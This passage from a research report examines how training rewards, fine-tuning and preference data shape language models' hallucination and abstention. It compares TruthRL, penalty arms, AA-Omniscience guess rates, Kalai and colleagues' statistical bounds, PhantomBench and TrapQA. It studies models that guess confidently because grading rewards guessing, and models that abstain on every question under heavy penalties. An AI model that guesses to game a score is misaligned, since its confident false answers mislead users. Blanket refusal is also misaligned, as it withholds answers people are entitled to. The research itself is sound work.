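They then tested the models on questions with no answer. Some were math problems with a necessary fact removed, and others were questions such as "where are all aliens located?" All four models refused less often after training. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. Llama-3.1-8B refused 1% or less of the questions in each of the three test sets after training. As in TruthRL, the models rarely refused even before training, with average refusal rates between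 0 and 20%, so the rates had little room to fall.

The team then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. On the word problems, the Qwen model now refused 85% of the time and Llama 79%. Accuracy on solvable problems fell somewhat, with Qwen dropping from 90% to 85% on grade-school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on a set of 40 competition problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training.

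This remedy changed the questions as well as the reward. Most of the questions were solvable problems, on which "I don't know" still earned no more than a wrong answer. The models learned to say it on the other questions, where it was rewarded, so binary grading on most of the questions did not prevent abstention.

But noticing that a problem lacks a premise is different from noticing a gap in one's own knowledge. The instruction-tuned Qwen refused 99% of the unanswerable factual questions, but the evaluation included no answerable ones for comparison, so a model that refused every question outside mathematics would have done just as well. The scoring also counted only the exact words "I don't know" as a refusal, so a model that explained why a problem had no solution could have counted as hallucinating.

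### Varying the reward for abstaining

Wei and colleagues also tried three rewards for abstaining with Llama on CRAG, keeping +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. The binary arm is a fourth case, with a reward of −1 for abstaining. If the reward for abstaining is r, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above (1 + r) ÷ 2. The table shows this confidence threshold for each arm. The model had documents to read in all four arms.

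| Reward for abstaining | Confidence threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (binary) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstention rises at every step, as the grading-incentive account predicts, but later steps remove fewer wrong answers for each right answer lost. The small change in reward from −1 to −0.5 removes many wrong answers, almost five for each right answer lost, whereas the change from 0 to 0.5 removes fewer than one.

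The same reward can have different effects on different models. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave two models medical multiple-choice questions with an "I don't know" option. With an abstention reward of 0, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B abstained on 78% of questions and Qwen3-4B on 16%. With a reward of 0.3, Granite abstained on every question and Qwen on 41%. The test set had only about 100 questions, so chance could move each figure by several points, but not by enough to explain those gaps.

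Granite almost never abstained on open-ended mathematics before training, and its abstention rate was zero after training with an abstention reward of −0.25. Jha and colleagues attribute this to insufficient exploration, meaning the model abstained too rarely for training to reinforce abstention.

### Reward arms on reasoning models

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) started from Qwen3-8B, a fully trained reasoning model. Its method, Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, compares each response with web documents and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing and earns as much as a right answer, so despite its name, this is not a binary reward in the sense used elsewhere in this report.

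A model could earn the full reward by always abstaining. To discourage this, training also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting behavior. Keeping its existing right answers adds no penalty, so the easiest improvement is to replace only the wrong ones.

The results fit that reasoning. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, Qwen3-8B's wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of questions, and it abstained on 55.2%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3%, with 27.5% abstentions. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22% to 40% on PopQA and from 49% to 61% on GPQA. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell by about 2 points on PopQA and 5 on GPQA. When required to answer every question, the model was slightly more accurate than before on both tests, so the drop does not reflect lost knowledge. The model also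 became more selective in long answers. Its biographies went from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

In another arm, the reward was a language model's rating of overall quality. Errors barely fell, from 71.2% to 68.8% on PopQA and from 50.0% to 48.0% on GPQA, so extra training alone can't explain the improvement. The experiment shows how many errors a reward can remove from a reasoning model, but without an arm that rewarded only correct answers, it doesn't measure how many a binary reward adds.

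In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B with different penalties for errors, including no penalty. The model solved logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, with room for a long chain of reasoning. With no penalty, it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1 point, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. The no-penalty run used slightly different training settings to keep its output in the required format. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on everything. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse mathematically.

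They also trained Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems in the MATH benchmark:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | near 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 cut errors by almost half and lowered accuracy by 1 point. Raising the penalty to 10 cut the error rate by another 3.5 points but lowered accuracy by almost 25 points. That trade is sensible when an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but few developers competing on accuracy would accept it.

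These puzzles and problems depend little on obscure facts, so the results show that rewards also affect errors of reasoning. Mohamadi and colleagues compare the trained models with each other, which again measures removable errors. None of these studies takes a model that reasons at length and compares it, over repeated runs, with versions trained on each kind of reward.

In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (October 2026), He, He and colleagues compared several rewards on Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no instruction tuning. The training questions were half mathematics and half HotpotQA. They wanted one model that could follow any confidence target stated in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues had proposed. An earlier method used the right penalties but produced the same abstention rate at every target. He and colleagues traced this to GRPO's division by the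 standard deviation. This division cancels the size of the penalty whenever a group contains only two of the three outcomes, as most mixed groups did.

Without that division, and with a further change to keep training stable, abstention rose from about 19% at a 10% target to 49% at a 90% target. Abstention in the binary and ternary arms hardly changed with the target. When the model had to answer every question, its average accuracy over eight benchmarks was only slightly lower with the new method, at 46.6% compared with 47.1% for the binary arm.

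The benefit depended heavily on the subject. He and colleagues score each model so that wrong answers lose more points at higher targets and abstaining on every question earns zero. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the average score rose from −0.16 in the binary arm to +0.06. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts, it rose from −0.21 to −0.11, so the model would still have done better by never answering. He and colleagues point to missing factual knowledge, and the model could answer only about 5% of those questions correctly. That doesn't fully explain the negative score, though, because a model that recognised what it didn't know could have abstained.

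## What do training stages and released models show?

The starting models in TruthRL already guessed most of the time when they lacked the right answer. They weren't reasoning models, so reasoning training can't have caused that guessing. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training are the most likely causes.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Supervised fine-tuning makes each word of an example response more likely. Suppose one example is a question about a minor poet's birthday, answered with the correct date. A model that learned the date in pretraining can match the example by recalling it. A model that didn't can either memorize this one date or become more likely to answer any birthday question with a date. In the second case, it will also guess dates for people outside the training examples.

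The people who write the examples can't easily prevent this, because the best response depends on what the model knows. The same example could teach a large model to recall and a small one to guess.

An older experiment supports part of this argument. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied how many fine-tuning examples contained facts the model didn't know. The model learned those examples more slowly than the rest, and as it learned them, it made more errors on facts it already knew. TruthRL's fine-tuning run is more direct evidence about abstention, because both models stopped abstaining after they learned to imitate reference answers.

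Fine-tuning can also teach abstention if developers match the examples to the model's knowledge. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta generated factual questions from the pretraining text, sampled several answers from the model, and created refusals for questions the model kept getting wrong. Yet Llama-3.1-8B, which belongs to that family, was one of the two models that guessed so often in TruthRL. Perhaps there were too few of these examples, or a later stage of training weakened their effect.

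### Preferences for confident answers

In preference training, a person might compare a specific answer with "I don't know". Suppose the answer has probability p of being right, and the person notices a wrong answer with probability c. If they prefer the answer unless they notice an error, this is how often it wins:

- chance that the answer wins = 1 − (1 − p) × c

The answer wins more than half the time when p, its chance of being correct, is above 1 − 1 ÷ (2c), where c is the share of errors the rater notices. This works like a confidence threshold of 50% for a rater who notices every error and 37.5% for one who notices 80% of them. If the rater notices fewer than half, the answer wins most comparisons even when it is certain to be wrong. Preference training can then encourage guessing much as a binary reward does, although nobody chose to reward guessing.

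People may also dislike expressions of doubt for their own sake. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found a bias against uncertain language in the human preference data used for this kind of training. This result also predates 2025, and developers may have since changed how they collect preferences.

### Twelve reasoning models and their counterparts

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared twelve reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts. The models answered questions from memory, using SimpleQA and 17,944 questions from TriviaQA, an easier test of general knowledge. The table groups the reasoning models by training recipe and shows the percentage of correct answers, with the counterpart's score first.

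| Reasoning model | Counterpart | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning** | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Same model, reasoning off | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| GLM-4-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | GLM-4-32B-Base | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| **Reinforcement learning only** | | | |
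| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B-Base | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| **Fine-tuning only** | | | |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
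| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B-Base | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models with both kinds of training improved on both tests, though some of the SimpleQA gains were tiny. GLM-4-Z1-32B, for example, gained 0.6 points, or about 26 questions. The average of the two scores fell for each of the other eight models.

Yao and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning helps a well-trained model retrieve its knowledge. They think fine-tuning alone teaches a model the form of reasoning but not how to search effectively for facts, and that reinforcement learning alone is unstable. To support this, they checked the wrong answers of one model from each group for two faults. In the first, the reasoning keeps returning to the same flawed idea, sometimes until the model runs out of space. In the second, the final answer differs from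 the one the reasoning reached.

On SimpleQA, both faults were most common in DeepMath-Zero, which had only reinforcement learning. On TriviaQA, they appeared in at most 19% of its wrong answers, or about 12 in every 100 questions. Even if the model would otherwise have answered all of those questions correctly, the faults would not account for its full 20-point drop.

In one example of the second fault, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B expressed doubt before answering and could have abstained. Asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a jazz band, it settled on Freddie Keppard in its reasoning but noted that it wasn't "100% sure". It then answered "Fred Hager" without any sign of doubt. Yao and colleagues list Keppard as the correct answer, but the founder was Jelly Roll Morton.

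The size of the change to a model's weights is not a good explanation either. The average difference in weights between a model and its counterpart was almost 300 times as large for GLM-4-Z1-32B as for DeepMath-Zero, yet GLM improved on TriviaQA and DeepMath-Zero got much worse.

Calibration fits the pattern better. Yao and colleagues asked each question ten times and measured confidence as the share of replies that gave the most common answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from 14.6 to 12 percentage points for GLM-4-Z1-32B, but widened by 1.5 to 7.3 points for three models from the other two groups. Some training recipes may therefore worsen calibration as well as accuracy.

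### What these comparisons can't separate

The main scores measure accuracy, which is a poor measure of how often a model guesses, as the comparison of o1 and o3 showed. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than V3 on SimpleQA, but it could have made either more or fewer errors, because the remaining replies could be wrong answers or abstentions. A reply that repeats itself until it reaches the length limit also counts as a failure, though it may never give a false answer.

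Several pairs don't compare a model before and after reasoning training. The two versions of Qwen3-32B have the same weights and differ only in whether the model reasons before answering. Yao and colleagues compared R1 with V3, which had already learned to follow instructions, because V3's base model was too expensive to run. They gave base models three worked examples to show the format. They acknowledge that they studied released models without controlling the training data, number of training steps or other settings.

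Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point about the field in general in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*. A label such as "RL-only" describes a whole recipe, in which the data, reward and optimizer often change together. The optimizer, the procedure that turns rewards into changes to the model, can matter as much as the reward. For example, the penalties that He and colleagues tested worked properly only after a change to the optimizer, GRPO.

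The effects of different training stages can also cancel out. If fine-tuning raised a model's guess rate by 20 points and a later reward lowered it by 20, a comparison of the first and last versions would show no change.

Researchers disagree even about whether hallucination rises or falls overall. Hu and colleagues contrast Yao and colleagues' results with a study by Li and Ng, who found that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues searched 58 sources for a case where a single change to a model, with everything else held constant, demonstrably improved its reasoning but made it less reliable on facts. They found none, but they consider the question unresolved because a lack of matched experiments doesn't show that there is no harm. Their test is also stricter than the grading-incentive account needs, because a binary reward could increase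 guessing whether or not it improved reasoning.

### Guess rates of current models

Leading reasoning models now differ widely in how often they guess. The table shows results from AA-Omniscience v1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The "effort" setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Developer | Effort | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
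| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Maximum | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |

Artificial Analysis published the OpenAI figures in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the Opus 5.5 figure in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the medium-effort figure on its results page. The Chinese technology site Huxiu reported the rise from 4% for Argon to 11% for Carbon in *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026).

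The figure for Fable 5.2 follows from two other scores on that page. The model got 79% of the questions right, and its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67. It therefore got about 12% wrong, which is about 57% of the 21% it didn't get right. Fable's high guess rate produces few errors because it gets so many questions right. With its guess rate, Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort could not get more than 11% of the questions wrong, even if it got none right.

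Knowing a lot isn't necessary for a low guess rate. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate on the results page, at 8%.

All the models in the table reason at length, so training a model to reason does not determine its guess rate. Rates have also varied widely across Google's models. Gemini 3 Pro had a guess rate of 88% in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its successor's rate was 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, and Argon's was later 4%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. These earlier results come from the original version of the test, so small differences from the newer figures mean little.

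The results don't show how Google achieved its low rates. A ternary reward could produce them, but so could fine-tuning on refusals, which Meta used, or preference data from people who check facts carefully. Google may have combined several of these methods.

Developers' own figures are hard to compare with these. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2% and, later the same day, as 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers would be its best estimate of the model's performance. Both figures are far below the 51% that Artificial Analysis measured, but the two organizations measured different things.

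### The same model with more or less reasoning

Gemini 4 Carbon's guess rate nearly triples from medium to high effort. The training is the same in both cases, so some of the variation between models may come from how much they reason when they answer. With a longer search, a model might find a plausible answer and give it instead of abstaining.

Other tests show no consistent effect. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested models on questions about a simulated grid, where the correct answers are always known. Turning on reasoning at medium effort raised GPT-5.5's overall hallucination rate only slightly, from 4.8% to 5.0%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at maximum effort. Most of that increase came from questions about cause and effect, where errors rose from 20% to 27%. On questions about uncertainty, the rate stayed close to 1%.

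*PhantomBench* (2026) tests how models respond to prompts about things that don't exist. Reasoning models hallucinated more than non-reasoning models overall, although they were more likely to abstain when asked directly whether something existed. But giving a model more room to reason didn't increase its hallucination rate, and GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium effort than at low. Longer reasoning is therefore unlikely to be the only reason reasoning models hallucinate more on these prompts, and their training could also contribute.

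### A leaderboard that penalises guessing

When it launched AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2025) criticised other tests for not penalising wrong answers, much as Kalai and colleagues do. Its main leaderboard, the Intelligence Index, now includes such a penalty. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index and a low guess rate for another 5%.

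A five per cent weight is enough to change the ranking. Gemini 4 Carbon's guess rate was 39 points lower than Claude Opus 5.5's, which added about 2 points to Carbon's index score, and Carbon led Opus by only about 1 point. With the same accuracy but Opus's guess rate, Carbon would have lost first place. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) also attributes part of Argon's improvement on the index to fewer hallucinations.

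The formula can lower a model's score when it gets one more question right, because the guess rate leaves out right answers. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets about 79 right and 12 wrong, and leaves 9 unanswered or only partly answered. If it turned one abstention into a right answer, its accuracy would rise by 1 point, but its guess rate would rise from 57% to 60%, because the same 12 errors would be divided by 20 questions instead of 21. With those weights, the index would gain 0.10 points from accuracy and lose 0.14 from the guess rate. A penalty on the error rate would avoid this problem.

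Google's falling guess rates are what we would expect if developers responded to such scores, although Google may have had other reasons to reduce guessing. OpenAI's guess rate first rose, from 81% for GPT-5 at high effort to 92% at maximum effort for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released the year after the test came out. The rate then fell with GPT-6 Astra.

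## How much comes from gaps in knowledge?

Pretraining largely determines how many questions a model lacks the answer to, and it is the subject of the other half of Kalai and colleagues' theory. They argue that a base model, one that has only been pretrained, will produce false statements even if all its training text is true.

### Judging statements and producing them

Kalai and colleagues connect producing text with a classification problem they call "Is-It-Valid". A classifier must label a plausible statement, such as "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1", as valid or an error. Half of the statements come from the training distribution and are all valid. The other half are picked at random from all the plausible errors.

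Any base model can do this job, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are E plausible errors, the model labels a statement valid when its probability is above 1/E. This inequality then holds for any base model:

- rate of false output ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ E) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it labels valid and those statements' share of the training distribution.

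To see where the 2 comes from, suppose the model wrongly accepts 10% of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the valid statements, so it misclassifies 10% overall. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/E, so together they make up at least 10% of the model's output. If δ is zero, statements the model rejects make up at least another 10%. Nearly all of that second share is errors, because each rejected valid statement has a probability of at most 1/E. Errors therefore make up about 20% of the output, twice the misclassification rate.

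Suppose the training text doesn't reveal someone's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half of the test. Its misclassification rate is therefore 50%, and the inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is almost identical, at 364/365.

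The correction for the number of valid statements is small here because a birthday has 364 wrong answers. The correction is 1 for a yes-or-no question, which makes the inequality useless, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.

They expect δ to be small because pretraining pushes it down. If the statements above the threshold had too little total probability, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor would fit the training text better, and training tends to find such simple improvements. This fits OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

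### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the singleton rate of the training text gives an estimate of the error rate. The singleton rate is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a calibrated base model should err on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

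The errors are about people whose birthdays never appear in the training data. The model may have memorised birthdays that appear once, but these singletons matter because of a statistical method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. As Kalai and colleagues explain in the supplement to the *Nature* version, the share of observations that occur exactly once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. If a fifth of the butterflies in a net are the only ones of their species in it, the chance that the next butterfly will be of a new species is roughly one in five.

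The singleton rate is the number of people whose birthday appears exactly once, divided by the total number of birthday mentions. If a text mentions Einstein's birthday eight times and two other people's birthdays once each, the singleton rate is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%, even though two of the three people appear only once.

With N training examples, the full bound holds with at least 99% probability:

- rate of false output ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

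For birthdays, the first correction subtracts about half a percentage point from the guaranteed error rate. The next allows for an unrepresentative sample. With a million examples it subtracts 11.8 points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of only about 8%, even with perfect calibration. With 100 million examples, the guarantee rises to about 18%. One should therefore expect an error rate of at least 20% with a very large training set, but 20% is not a strict minimum for every set.

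The lower bound on hallucination can't be raised much in general. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which introduced an earlier form of the bound, describes a simple calibrated program that memorises its training facts and sometimes outputs a random unseen statement. This program hallucinates at close to the estimated rate of missing facts.

In the simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, which used very simple language models, Miao and Kearns (2025) found that hallucination rose from about 0% to about 50% as the share of facts seen only once in training went from 0% to 100%. Hallucination stayed below that share because miscalibration rose too. They also deliberately added miscalibration by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which halved hallucination in some cases.

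The bound applies to arbitrary facts, such as the year *The Shining* came out. A model can work out that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen the comparison. Some unseen facts about the world are also partly predictable, so a model can sometimes produce a fact that was missing from its training text. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemical formulas and DNA sequences, and the models made more correct discoveries when more of the training facts appeared only once.

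### Why the bound doesn't apply to a model that abstains

If the training text gives everyone's birthday and a model still replies "I don't know" to every question, it never says anything false. But it puts all its probability on a reply that never occurs in the text, so δ is 1, the highest possible value. The inequality's lower bound on the error rate is then slightly below zero, which any error rate satisfies.

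A calibrated base model abstains about as often as its training text does, and people seldom write that they don't know something. An obituary writer who can't find a date of birth usually leaves it out. Later training can make the model abstain more often, but this increases δ. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated", using calibration in the narrow sense of imitating the text. A model that abstained whenever it was unsure could still accurately estimate how likely it was to be right.

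Gaps in knowledge determine which questions a model can get wrong, but not whether it tries to answer them. In TruthRL, changing only the reward turned most of Qwen's wrong answers into abstentions.

### When models are told to answer

Errors closely follow gaps in knowledge when a model has little chance to abstain. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and told them to provide only the list. Only one of the 912 combinations of model and topic resulted in a refusal. An automated system checked whether each reference was real, and a language model judged its relevance.

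Among 16 models with known sizes, parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a model) explained 42% of the variation in quality, and the number of publications on the topic explained another 18%. In the fitted formula, making a model ten times larger raises quality about as much as choosing a topic with over a thousand times as many publications. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model with a known size, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million publications, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32.

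Larger models also recalled less famous papers. The median real paper that Llama 3.1 8B produced had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. These are correlations, and the publication counts only approximate what was in the training text. But we would expect this pattern if rare facts are the ones that models fail to learn.

### The same gap for every model

Comparing models on real facts mixes up how much they know with how readily they guess. *PhantomBench* avoids this by using 62,411 invented terms and names. Jung and Gonen recombined pieces of real ones to create examples such as "levamisole dermatitis" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents.

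No model can know when a nonexistent term originated. Every reply except an abstention counts as a hallucination, so the error rate and the guess rate are the same. The table shows this rate for some of the models tested, on a subset of about a thousand invented terms. The last three columns are for questions worded as if the term were real.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
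|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grouped as reasoning models** | | | | |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 2% | 41% | 31% | 44% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9% | 67% | 43% | 59% |
| **Other models** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 11% | 6% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 55% | 32% | 44% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |

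A knowledge gap can't explain the differences between these models, because they all have the same gap. It also can't explain why GPT-OSS at medium effort treats 2% of the terms as real when asked whether they exist, but gives a meaning for 41% of them.

The largest models often did worse, although wider knowledge might be expected to make a made-up term easier to recognise. Llama-3.3-70B explained 51% of the invented terms, about twice as many as the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B did worse than Qwen3-14B on every type of question.

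The higher rates for reasoning models don't show that training with a binary reward caused them. Gemma-3-12B, which isn't in the reasoning group, guessed more than either reasoning model whenever the question presupposed that the term was real. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had no reinforcement learning of its own, so a binary reward could have influenced it only through the examples it imitated. The benchmark has no pair of models that differ only in reasoning training. The reasoning models' rates also leave out replies that ran out of space before reaching an answer, which happened often with GPT-OSS at medium effort.

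Models that make up a meaning for an invented term such as "levamisole dermatitis" probably also make things up about obscure real diseases. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and subject, abstention rates on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with those on rare real concepts, but only 0.31 with those on common ones.

### Errors with the facts available

Some wrong answers don't come from gaps in knowledge. Hu, Tong and colleagues built a test called TrapQA for *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026). It includes 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a short biography that fits both people and one fact that rules out one of them. For example, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi until it adds that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. The model has to choose the right name without searching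 the web.

The researchers also asked the model separately about the decisive fact for each scientist, so they could sort the questions by whether it knew both facts.

| Model | Thinking | Error rate | Error rate with both facts known | Error rate otherwise | Share of errors with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 40% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 2.6% | 29% | 36% |
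| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2% | 34.5% | 41% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6% | 6.0% | 28% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 19% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.1% | 2.6% | 27% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 35% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 6.2% | 37% | 53% |

Between 36% and 80% of the errors were on questions where the model had stated both facts correctly. Some of those correct statements may have been lucky guesses, so these shares may be too high. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models could compare the candidates when given the facts, but often failed to recall the right fact and use it.

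Gemini knew both facts for about 97% of the questions, so most of its errors were bound to be on those questions, even though its error rate was about ten times as high on the rest. The 80% figure therefore doesn't show that gaps caused only 20% of its errors. A better way to estimate the effect of gaps is to calculate how many errors would remain if the questions with a missed fact had the same error rate as the others. By that calculation, closing the gaps would remove 7% of the errors for DeepSeek without reasoning and 58% for Claude at high thinking, with the other configurations in between. This assumes that the two sets of questions are otherwise equally hard, which they may not be.

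Hu, Tong and colleagues think that associations common in the training text lead models to the wrong answer, but they couldn't examine that text. Fame alone doesn't explain the errors, since every model did better when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. The questions also force a choice between two names, so they don't test whether the models would have abstained if allowed. Gemini's low error rates need some caution because the researchers used Gemini to help write the questions.

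A companion set has 500 everyday questions, each containing all the information needed to answer it. In the example that motivated the set, the user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which would leave the car at home. Error rates on the set ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

### Stored facts that a model can't recall

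More thinking sharply reduced errors for Claude and DeepSeek in TrapQA. It also raised the share of questions for which they recalled both facts, from 76% to 86% for Claude and from 60% to 79% for DeepSeek. These gains suggest that some apparent gaps in knowledge are failures of recall.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when given the text before it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of them in reverse. An example of a direct question would be "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", and its reverse would be "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

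GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts without reasoning, and 11–12% with it. Errors on rare facts came mainly from failed recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. Without reasoning, it recalled only 63% of the stored rare facts, compared with 85% of the stored popular ones.

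Small models have much larger gaps. Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. Wikipedia facts are relatively prominent, so leading models may well have larger gaps on more obscure subjects. The passage leading up to a fact can also help a model guess it, which would make some facts appear stored when they aren't.

Reasoning helped reasoning models recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those they hadn't stored. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning helps recall in *Thinking to Recall*, using models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Most of their questions needed only one fact, so there was little to work out step by step.

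They found two ways that reasoning improves accuracy. One is extra computation, which helps whatever the reasoning text says. On 1,000 SimpleQA questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was 20.6% without reasoning and about 28% with it. When they replaced its reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length, its accuracy was 26.2%. Very long filler helped less than filler of moderate length.

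The other mechanism is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to find. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave the wrong name without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and got it right. The researchers then extracted the related facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This helped more than filler of similar length. However, recalling wrong facts during reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely.

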